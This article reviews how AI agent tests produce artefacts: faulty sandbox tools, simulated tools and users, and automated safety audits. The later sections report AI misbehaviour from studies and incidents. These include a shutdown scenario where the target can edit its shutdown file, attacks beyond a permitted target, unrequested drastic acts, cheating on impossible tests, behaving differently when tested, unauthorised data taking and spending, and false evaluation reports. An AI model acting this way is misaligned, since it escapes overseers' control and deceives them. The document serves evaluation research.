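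The car rental tool creates a similar contradiction. Its confirmation message includes the rental's end time, but the stored reservation does not. No AgentDojo task uses this tool, so the defect has not affected any score.

Dates can conflict too. Voroshilov gives the agent the date 11 August 2026 in its instructions. If a tool in such a sandbox took the date from the host computer instead, a deadline could be still ahead by the agent's date but already past by the tool's.

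Some contradictory records are realistic, however. Voroshilov gave fifteen email addresses a second record with conflicting details because small companies do keep records like that. Even without pressure from the manager, the agent emailed one to five people per run whose eligibility was unclear from the records. Voroshilov counted these cases separately from those in which the agent had widened its search. The duplicates belong in the test because the target environment would contain them, whereas a real calendar would not keep listing a cancelled meeting as if it were still on.

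### Why a silent wrong answer does more harm than an error message

After an error message, an agent can try again, use another tool or report the problem, but a plausible wrong answer gives it no sign that anything is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues measured the difference in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four models on 30 tasks, and about 2,100 of the runs included a deliberate fault.

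In one task, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and reported $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such an answer a fabrication because it states a wrong or unsupported value as fact, but the word is harsh for a correct sum of incomplete data.

To isolate the effect, they kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned:

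| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Fabrication | Agent admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Kraishan found a similar pattern with six models. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but treated a plausible wrong value as one in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool worked normally, so some apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms.

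Telling the agent to be careful did not help much. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, which reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial results. An agent that has not noticed missing data has no reason to think the instruction applies. Neither study used the strongest models now available, which may notice more.

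Silent faults also mislead the tester. A text search of the transcript can find an error message, but a silent fault leaves only an ordinary tool call, an ordinary reply and a wrong conclusion, which together look just like a mistake by the agent. A false crash in firmware is easier to notice because the emulator stops and records an address.

Silent faults do not always lower an agent's score more than obvious ones, though. Kraishan compared the final state of each environment with that of a separate run without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation, but runs that lost a tool matched only 39.9% of the time. The wrong values often affected only what the agent told the user, which this comparison did not cover.

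### Real tools fail too

A developer might defend an unreliable sandbox by arguing that real services also time out, lose connections and return incomplete data. On this view, an agent that works only with perfect tools is not ready for use, so a test with broken tools may be more realistic than one with working tools.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of unreliability by running one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on timetable tasks and rejecting its tool calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model scored noticeably lower at 0.1 and lower again at 0.3, especially on long and difficult tasks. The evidence is thin because they used only one of their six subject areas, with a single task for each combination of length and difficulty, and presented the results only as coloured grids.

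An agent should be able to cope with such rejections. In the main experiment, this model took an average of 156 steps per task. If every step were one tool call, it would meet about 16 rejections per task at a rejection probability of 0.1 and about 47 at 0.3. But each rejection is independent, so a second attempt usually works. The chance that three attempts in a row fail is 0.1% at a probability of 0.1 and 2.7% at 0.3. A lower score here is evidence of how the agent handles errors, because a deployed tool could also reject a call and accept it a moment later.

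In a real outage, a server that is down for one call is likely to be down for the next. Kaynar and colleagues therefore distinguish transient faults, where each retry has a 50% chance of working, from persistent ones, where retrying never helps and the agent needs another source of data. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, can make the network fail at the start of a task or at intervals during it.

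A simulated fault is realistic if the deployed service could have given the same reply after the same calls. An outage, for example, would not make a search tool return the whole database because the agent misspelled a field name, so a stub that does this is unrealistic unless the real tool does it too. Testers can tell real firmware crashes from false ones in the same way.

A fault can also be possible but far too frequent. A real health-record system might occasionally confirm an entry and then lose it, but MedAgentBench does so every time. Rates matter because a test score applies to deployment only if the faults are about as common there. If an agent succeeds at a rate *s*₀ without a fault and *s*₁ with it, and the fault affects a share *q* of real tasks, its expected success rate in use is

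(1 − *q*)*s*₀ + *q**s*₁.

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with working tools and 50% of the time during an outage. If outages affect 2% of real tasks, it will succeed in 79.4% of them. A test that imposes an outage on every run would produce a 50% success rate, which is a useful measure of resilience but a poor forecast of performance in real use. An impossible fault affects no real tasks (*q* = 0), so the agent's performance under that fault doesn't affect its real success rate.

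Testers can make this calculation only if they know which runs contained a fault. *DuMateBench* specifies the type, timing, duration and probability of each fault in advance and logs when it occurs. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from tool errors, generates its faults from a fixed random seed, so a tester can replay them exactly. With those records, a tester can report runs with and without faults separately. An accidental fault like those in Voroshilov's pilot affects an unknown number of runs, so the tester may have to discard every run.

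## When a language model plays the tools or the user

Hand-written stubs take time to build, so some testers have a language model write the tools' replies instead. Given a description of the tool and the agent's request, the model generates a reply that the real service might have returned. τ-Bench also uses a language model to play its customers. This makes a test environment quick to build and easy to change, but the agent is then responding to a second model's guesses about what real tools or customers would say.

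### What the model receives and returns

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code assembles a prompt from:

- the name and description of the server that offers the tool;
- the name and description of the tool, with a schema listing the arguments it accepts;
- the arguments the agent supplied;
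- the earlier simulated calls and their results.

The language model writes a result. The code passes it to the agent and adds it to the history for the next call.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write this as

ô*ₜ₊₁* ~ *p*(· | *d*, *hₜ*, *aₜ*),

where *d* is the description of the environment, *hₜ* is the history so far, *aₜ* is the agent's latest action and ô*ₜ₊₁* is the simulated reply. Nothing in the formula stands for the actual state of the environment, such as which files exist or how much money is in an account. The model has to work that out from the history at every step.

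When an agent deletes `report.txt`, a real terminal prints nothing. If the agent tries to open the file twenty steps later, the terminal should report that it does not exist. A language model simulating the terminal gives the right answer only if it connects this request with the earlier delete command, which printed nothing.

### ToolEmu and its check by people

Testing agents this way goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues published in 2023 to find risky behaviour without using real tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases covering nine categories of risk. A language model also judged the agent's safety. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) notes that ToolEmu's developers checked the model's judgements against human ones.

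Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were risks that could really occur. The *Taxonomy* calls the other 31.2% a "false positive rate". This is the share of flagged failures that were false, but it is easy to misread as the share of safe runs that were flagged. For example, if ToolEmu flagged 32 of 100 runs and 22 of those failures were real, 31% of the flagged failures would be false. If it also missed no real failures, the other 78 runs would be safe, and it would have flagged only 10 of them, or 13%.

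The 31.2% may include both unrealistic tool replies and mistakes by the judge. It also depends on whether the reviewers knew the real tool well enough to recognise an impossible reply. Firmware analysts have the same difficulty when they use a chip's manual to decide whether a crash could happen on the real chip.

Later work made the simulated replies more convincing. For *StableToolBench* (2024), three people compared real and simulated replies from 70 web services and could not reliably tell which were real. If anything, they found the simulated ones more lifelike. *StableToolBench* considers this sufficient because a simulated weather service needs to give a reasonable temperature, not today's temperature. That is fair for a single question, but less adequate when the agent compares the forecast with a second tool's data, because two reasonable temperatures can still contradict each other.

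### Why replies drift over a long run

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses "state drift" to mean the silent loss of earlier changes when a simulator has no persistent memory. A longer history helps only up to a point because, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out, a realistic environment's state may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt, so the prompt can omit a fact the simulator needs. Drift also gets worse when the agent reaches situations absent from the simulator's training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators whose replies then diverge from any real environment.

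Like stateless firmware emulators, these simulators lack state, but the resulting errors look different. A stateless emulator handles each read independently, while a language model has its previous replies in its context and usually stays consistent with them, even when they are wrong.

Long and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent was carrying a tissue box and issued a "put" command that the game does not support. The real game would have left the box in the agent's hands. The simulator returned a message that the box was in place, and its later messages were consistent with this, so the agent completed the task in a simulated state that did not match the real game.

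Testers have less reason to examine a success like this one than they would a crash.

### The same agents in real and simulated environments

The most direct check is to give one agent the same tasks in the simulated and real environments. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a useful third measurement by repeating the actions from each simulated run, unchanged, in the real environment. Long and colleagues also adopted this measurement.

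*From Word to World* used small models fine-tuned on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs per environment. Long and colleagues compared a model given a plain prompt with their own system, Trace2Env, which gives the simulator both notes from past runs and a stored record of the current state.

| Environment | Simulator | Success, real | Success, simulated | Success, actions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
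| ALFWorld | Prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |
| ALFWorld | Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | Fine-tuned | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | Fine-tuned | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | Fine-tuned | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The fine-tuned rows are averages over seven agents, using the simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B. "Real" means the original program. SciWorld and TextWorld are text games and WebShop is a mock online shop, so these results show how well a model imitates other software.

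In the first row, the simulated success rate was only four points too high, yet almost none of the successful runs could have happened in the real game. The same agent really can do 93% of the tasks, so these are not artefactual successes in the usual sense. With the real game's replies, it would presumably have noticed that "put" did not work and tried something else. A tester would have got roughly the right overall score, but anyone reading the transcripts to learn how the agent works would have been studying events that the game does not allow.

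Averages can also hide large errors for individual agents. In SciWorld, the average success rate with the fine-tuned simulator was about three points too low. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 46% in the simulator and 66% in the real game, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 50% in the simulator and 37% in the real game, so the simulator reversed their ranking.

In WebShop, the simulator underestimated every agent's success rate but ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. It would be reasonable for choosing between these agents, but its estimates of how often they succeed would be poor.

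In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with live web services. They tested three agent models on 158 requests, using two search methods with each model. The agents succeeded much less often when GPT-4o simulated the services than with the real ones. When the simulator was MirrorAPI, a smaller model trained on about 95,000 requests and replies, their success rate was close to that with the real services.

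GPT-4o handled bad requests poorly. On calls that services outside MirrorAPI's training data had rejected, a judge rated GPT-4o's replies 2.1 out of 10 for following the documentation and the request, and MirrorAPI's 8.3. But Guo and colleagues removed every request that involved a broken tool before comparing MirrorAPI with the real services, so the agreement they found covers only working tools.

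Plain prompting therefore made agents look better in the text games and worse with the web services, so a tester can't correct for this error by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The trained simulators were more accurate, but training them required collecting thousands of real interactions.

### Keeping the state in code

The obvious remedy, which worked for firmware, is to store the state outside the component that generates replies. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that backs each simulated environment with a SQLite database, so that a tool call becomes a database query. If the agent deletes a record, later queries won't find it, however many steps have passed.

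Writing tools as ordinary code also makes runs repeatable. Gurram's weather, medical and retail tools are hand-written programs, and replaying 10,396 stored calls through them reproduced every original result, except for the dates in forecasts.

The drawback is the labour. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) says that reliable tools backed by real databases or files usually take substantial manual effort. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built around personal apps such as Instagram and the workplace platform Lark, reduces this by having a language model write the code in advance:

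1. People make valid calls to the real service and record its replies.
2. A language model alters these calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field or supplying contradictory values. The software sends them to the real service and records those replies too.
3. A language model writes a Python program for each tool from the recorded examples. The program takes the current data and a call, and returns the new data and a reply.
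4. During the test, the agent uses these programs. A request to add an event to a calendar fails if the stored data contain no such calendar.

On 50 calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded and half failed, this code reproduced the real outcome 94% of the time. A version based only on the documentation did so 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Documentation for web services often leaves out constraints and error handling.

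Some systems divide the work between code and a model. In *ParaAgent* (2026), fixed rules check each request, a fine-tuned model answers the valid ones, and a cache stores replies for reuse. *Gecko* (2026) combines an argument checker, a reply generator, and a component that estimates the task's current state.

A test environment that stores its state can still get it wrong if a language model decides how that state changes. Liu and colleagues tested this step on its own by giving seven models the complete current state, the tool's source code and one call, and asking for the reply and the resulting changes. The models got the state right at least 97.5% of the time when the call changed nothing, but when it did change something, even the best model was right in only 23% of cases.

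In cases with three to six changes, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 81.5% of the time but the right state only 14% of the time. When the state was wrong, the agent would often still see a normal confirmation, as it does from MedAgentBench's simulated writes.

These figures probably understate how well the models would perform in practice. A single wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields, such as timestamps, could not be predicted without running the code. The main experiment also ran the models with their reasoning modes off. But the task was easier in one respect than normal use, where a simulator has to reconstruct the state from the history before updating it.

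Trace2Env raised the share of ALFWorld runs that survived replay from 3% to 85%, but stored state may not account for all of that improvement, because the system also added notes about how the game works. In the tissue-box example, the prompted simulator's error came from missing information about the game, which has no "put" command, and not from losing track of earlier events.

Long and colleagues tested the two parts separately in another test, which used single replies. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding state storage alone raised this to 70.8, adding the notes to the prompt alone raised it to 74.4, and the full system reached 75.9. Stored state should matter more over long runs than for single replies, but the game results do not separate the effects of the two parts.

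### Simulated users compared with people

A simulated customer is easier to check than a simulated tool, because a tester can hire people to play the same part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-Bench's retail tasks, where a customer might want to return a delivery or change an order.

They first changed only the model playing the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of almost nine percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of more than three points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

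For the comparison with people, the researchers first measured each task's difficulty by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person did four tasks.

The average simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, and with American participants the agent achieved 45.2%. This looks like reasonable agreement, but the errors at different levels partly cancelled out. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants' attempts. On those with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues measure this with a weighted average of the absolute gaps,

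Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. The result was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the overall averages.

Some of this pattern may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), which would put it in the 0% group. People would then seem to do better on it even if the simulation were perfect. The same effect makes tasks with high simulated scores look too easy. The study used the same simulated runs to sort the tasks and to compare them with people, so the understatement on hard tasks and the overstatement on moderate ones are probably smaller than they appear. New simulated runs on the 18 tasks would show by how much.

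This problem does not explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

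#### An easier customer

In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-Bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

The transcripts suggest this is because the agent had less to find out from a simulated customer and fewer misunderstandings to repair. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, email address and order number, while a person may say only that they need help with a return. Playing the customer, GPT-4o wrote a very short message in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. It was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people.

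Agents scored lower when tested with four models fine-tuned to imitate users than when tested with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than greater realism, so a simulator that makes the test harder is not necessarily more realistic.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to see who caused each failure. The simulated customer alone caused 40% of the failures in simulation, for instance by departing from its instructions, while human customers alone caused 62% of the failures in theirs. The simulated customer's failures look artefactual, and a better simulator should remove them. But because people cause failures too, a flawless simulated customer would raise the agent's score and move it further from the result with people.

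The human results are not a perfect standard either. The participants were playing a role, and someone who misreads a made-up errand might not make the same mistake with their own order. The automatic scorer also makes errors. In the larger study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures were successful.

Better instructions do not reliably fix the simulators. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the model to be less polite. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a more detailed persona based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

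### Cost, safety and rare situations

Simulation remains attractive because the alternatives are slow, risky or unavailable. The *Taxonomy* puts testing time at about 15 minutes for ToolEmu and eight hours for real sandboxes. An agent can make a dangerous transfer in a simulated bank without losing real money. Simulation also lets developers cover far more tools than they could build by hand. *ParaAgent*, for example, started from descriptions of 50,011 tools.

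A test that depends on real services can give a different score next year even if the agent has not changed. Guo and colleagues had to write new requests for their comparison because many of the services in the original benchmark no longer existed.

Rare situations are a stronger reason to use simulation, because a tester can produce a network failure or a furious customer whenever one is needed. *ParaAgent*'s simulator, for example, injects rate limits and network failures. But rare situations also provide the fewest real examples for training or checking a simulator, and the survey's account of drift suggests that the simulator's replies are least reliable there. A simulated emergency can reveal a weakness worth investigating, but it gives little indication of how often the agent would fail in a real one.

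For ordinary cases, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks from every domain and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. The same approach should work for tools wherever a real service is available and safe to use. The SciWorld results are a good reason to test every agent on the smaller set, because a simulator that is accurate on average can still be off by twenty points for one agent.

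## Misbehaviour recorded in artificial safety tests

Testers also use simulated environments to test whether a model will deceive its users or harm third parties. Waiting for this to happen in deployment would be reckless, so they have one model invent situations in which another might misbehave. These automated audits are the closest counterpart to fuzzing in AI testing. They have a similar weakness, because some failures they find come from situations no deployed model would meet.

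### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source audit tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company passed development to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditing model and the model under test separately.

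Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, and Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe the loop:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and the behaviour to look for, or picks one of more than 170 that come with Petri.
2. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the opening instructions, the user's messages and usually the descriptions of the tools.
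3. The model under test, called the target, replies or calls a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's result and continues the conversation.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for various kinds of misbehaviour.

*Measuring eval awareness* (Menon and Aranguri, 2026) includes a typical seed. The auditor gives the target a long programming project and, after six to eight tool calls, announces that a newer model is about to replace the target. The target can edit the file that will shut it down. If it ignores the announcement and keeps working, the auditor should roll back and try again when the target has more to lose.

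A high score from the judge corresponds to a crash in fuzzing. But an auditor with a seed like this one searches directly for the failure, while a fuzzer mainly searches for code that hasn't run yet and finds crashes along the way.

### How a search can favour implausible scenarios

Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated scenarios are implausible, and the target misbehaves in 40% of those but in only 2% of the plausible ones. The search will record 40 failures in implausible scenarios and 18 in plausible ones, so 69% of the failures will come from 10% of the scenarios. If the next round consists of variations on those failures, each as plausible as its original, and the target misbehaves at the same rates, 98% of the new failures will come from implausible scenarios.

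*AlphaPetri* describes a tool that evolves seeds for Petri. The tool's main signal is whether a scenario produced misbehaviour, but the paper also describes a realism screen, which should remove some of the least realistic scenarios.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a smaller search. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, which it spread over a median of five to nine branches per audit, and they picked the branch with the most concerning behaviour. This produced worse behaviour than an ordinary audit on all three models they tested. It also produced worse behaviour than audits that used a similar amount of computing to improve realism, but its transcripts were far less realistic than the ones from those audits.

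This fits the illustration but doesn't prove the mechanism. The comparison audits were optimised for realism, so they were bound to score well on it. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, so a judge had more chances to notice something odd.

### Impossible situations and forced choices

A finding can be an artefact of the test because the situation could not arise in real use, because the scenario leaves the model no reasonable alternative to misbehaving, or because the model treats the scenario as a test or a game.

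An impossible situation corresponds to a register value that the chip never returns, but it is harder to recognise because no manual lists the situations a model can meet. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied a shutdown scenario like the one above. They showed a judge model an audit transcript beside a transcript of real usage and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the audit as real, and a rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell the two apart.

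For the shutdown scenario, the rate stayed close to zero even when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code, evidently because the premise itself made it recognisable as a test. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and combining the detailed seed with the real materials raised it to 19.3%.

However, a scenario that is implausible today may become ordinary later. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for occur only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. Tests for these risks target future deployments, so comparing them with present usage can't settle whether they are realistic. Kissane and colleagues also found that their judge rated real conversations as less realistic when they contained harmful requests, so a low rating may reflect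 the subject matter more than the test's design.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that in ordinary Petri audits, much of the concerning behaviour of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, consisted of drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. These scenarios forced a choice on the model by combining documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and giving it no human to contact. In more realistic audits, GPT-5.5 had someone to contact and raised its concerns through the normal channel instead.

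Whether the original finding is an artefact depends on the deployment. An agent inside a company can usually reach a person, but one that runs overnight with a single outgoing email account may not be able to.

Some scenarios that seem to force a model to misbehave still leave it an acceptable option. Kissane and colleagues gave a model a bug to fix and a test that no fix could pass, and forbade it to change the test. The model could still have reported that the test was impossible to pass, so altering it would be a real failure, even though the assignment was contrived.

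### When the model recognises the test

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would otherwise avoid, because it believes nobody can get hurt. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may behave better than usual. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) call the first "simulation awareness" and the second "evaluation awareness", and they found both in one experiment.

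Researchers used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers measured whether the model would try to attack anyone else. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%. The other five models did so in 0% to 7%.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be too high, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked in 0.3% and 0% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. However, the possibility of a conduct test also came up much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning than in that of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not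 tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

The size of the error depends on how often the model sees through the test and how much this changes its conduct. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate *u* when it takes the situation for real and *v* when it doesn't, and that it sees through a share *r* of the tests. The recorded rate is

(1 − *r*)*u* + *r**v*,

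which differs from *u* by *r*(*v* − *u*). If *u* is 10% and the model recognises half the tests, a model that becomes careless in simulations (*v* = 30%) will score 20%, while one that becomes careful (*v* = 2%) will score 6%. The first result includes artefactual failures and the second includes artefactual successes.

*Improving audit realism with inference-time compute*, a shorter account of the work by Ahlqvist and colleagues, reports that reducing Claude models' awareness of being tested has increased their misbehaviour. It also reports that in some other developers' models, lower awareness is associated with less concerning behaviour. Testers therefore can't correct a score for test awareness without knowing how that awareness affects the particular model.

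### Making the same tests more realistic

The most direct way to find these artefacts is to make an audit more realistic and see whether the target behaves differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two changes on ten models: a classifier that checked each of the auditor's actions and sent implausible ones back for rewriting, and seeds that the developers had rewritten by hand. On Claude models, the rate at which targets said they were in a test fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

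Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The rewritten seeds placed the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with routine material, and some models missed it. This probably explains the drop, rather than greater trust in the scenario. Making a test more realistic can therefore weaken it and reduce the misbehaviour it records.

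Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. They ran 50 audits built around five versions of the impossible bug fix, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the share of runs in which the model cheated did not change significantly. They leave open whether the model's suspicions made no difference to this kind of cheating or the new audits were still not convincing enough to affect it.

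Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by having the target help to improve its own test. For every step of the audit, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A separate copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and after two rounds the copy picks the version that looks most like real usage. They tried this on 149 seeds:

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, refined | Misbehaviour score |
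|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

For all four models, the refined audits were less blatant and more gradual than the ordinary ones. The ordinary audits had tended to make the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the refined audits placed the harm inside routine work, it often complied, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 did not comply with the subtler requests, and it no longer faced the dramatic situations that had prompted its drastic acts. The ordinary audits had apparently understated Sonnet 4.6's misbehaviour and overstated GPT-5.5's.

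Part of the change may come from the audits drifting off their subject. For GPT-5.5, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its misbehaviour also fell on the seeds where the audit stayed on subject, so drift does not explain the whole change.

The audits remain easy to spot. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran targets inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so the auditor no longer had to invent the system prompt and tool descriptions. This raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate in coding audits from 9% to 21%. Even when the audits started from the first messages of 50 real programming sessions, so that the task was genuine, neither this method nor refinement by itself raised the win rate of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

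These percentages are better for comparing two versions of a test than for judging how realistic either one is. Menon and Aranguri showed judges the same pairs of transcripts in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as real 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second, and Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. With the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave the audits a win rate of 28% to 45%. When it rated transcripts one at a time, however, every audit scored below every real conversation, which would imply a win rate of zero. The study used only ten audits, but Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for their 32.8% figure.

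### Scenarios rebuilt from real usage

OpenAI has tried starting from real conversations instead of making invented ones more convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team measures misbehaviour in real traffic the same way to see how well the earlier results predicted it.

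These rebuilt conversations are much harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. These figures measure what a model can detect when asked, and it may not recognise a test unprompted. In tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

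The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one release to the next. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused problems before were right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The worst error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system. If the replay had matched the live system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As in firmware, small differences in the environment mattered more than the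 choice of inputs.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the correct tool results depend on files and services that have since changed. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, the researchers gave the model that simulated the tools the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these aids, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them.

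Replaying real usage works well for finding common misbehaviour but poorly for finding rare disasters. The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000, so a dangerous act that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly go undetected. Testers still need invented scenarios to test for such rare acts, and the realism of these scenarios is the hardest to check.

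### Incidents on real systems

Real incidents offer a check that does not depend on judging how realistic a test is. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June, and that the company often learned of them months later. In the cases Forlini describes, agents took data from a government website without permission, spent money they had no authority to use and tried to submit false reports about an evaluation. In two of them, the model's reasoning included questions about whether the action was allowed or ethical before the model went ahead.

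In these cases, models overstepped their permissions on real systems to finish a task, so the behaviour found in audits is not limited to simulations. The cases provide less evidence about ordinary use, because at least some arose while OpenAI was training or testing models with access to the live internet. OpenAI has since blocked that access.

The 19 cases also do not give a rate, because the article does not report how many runs they came from. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and could include only those it had noticed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider list from the evaluation group METR, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes it a better comparison for audits. But it also relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld.

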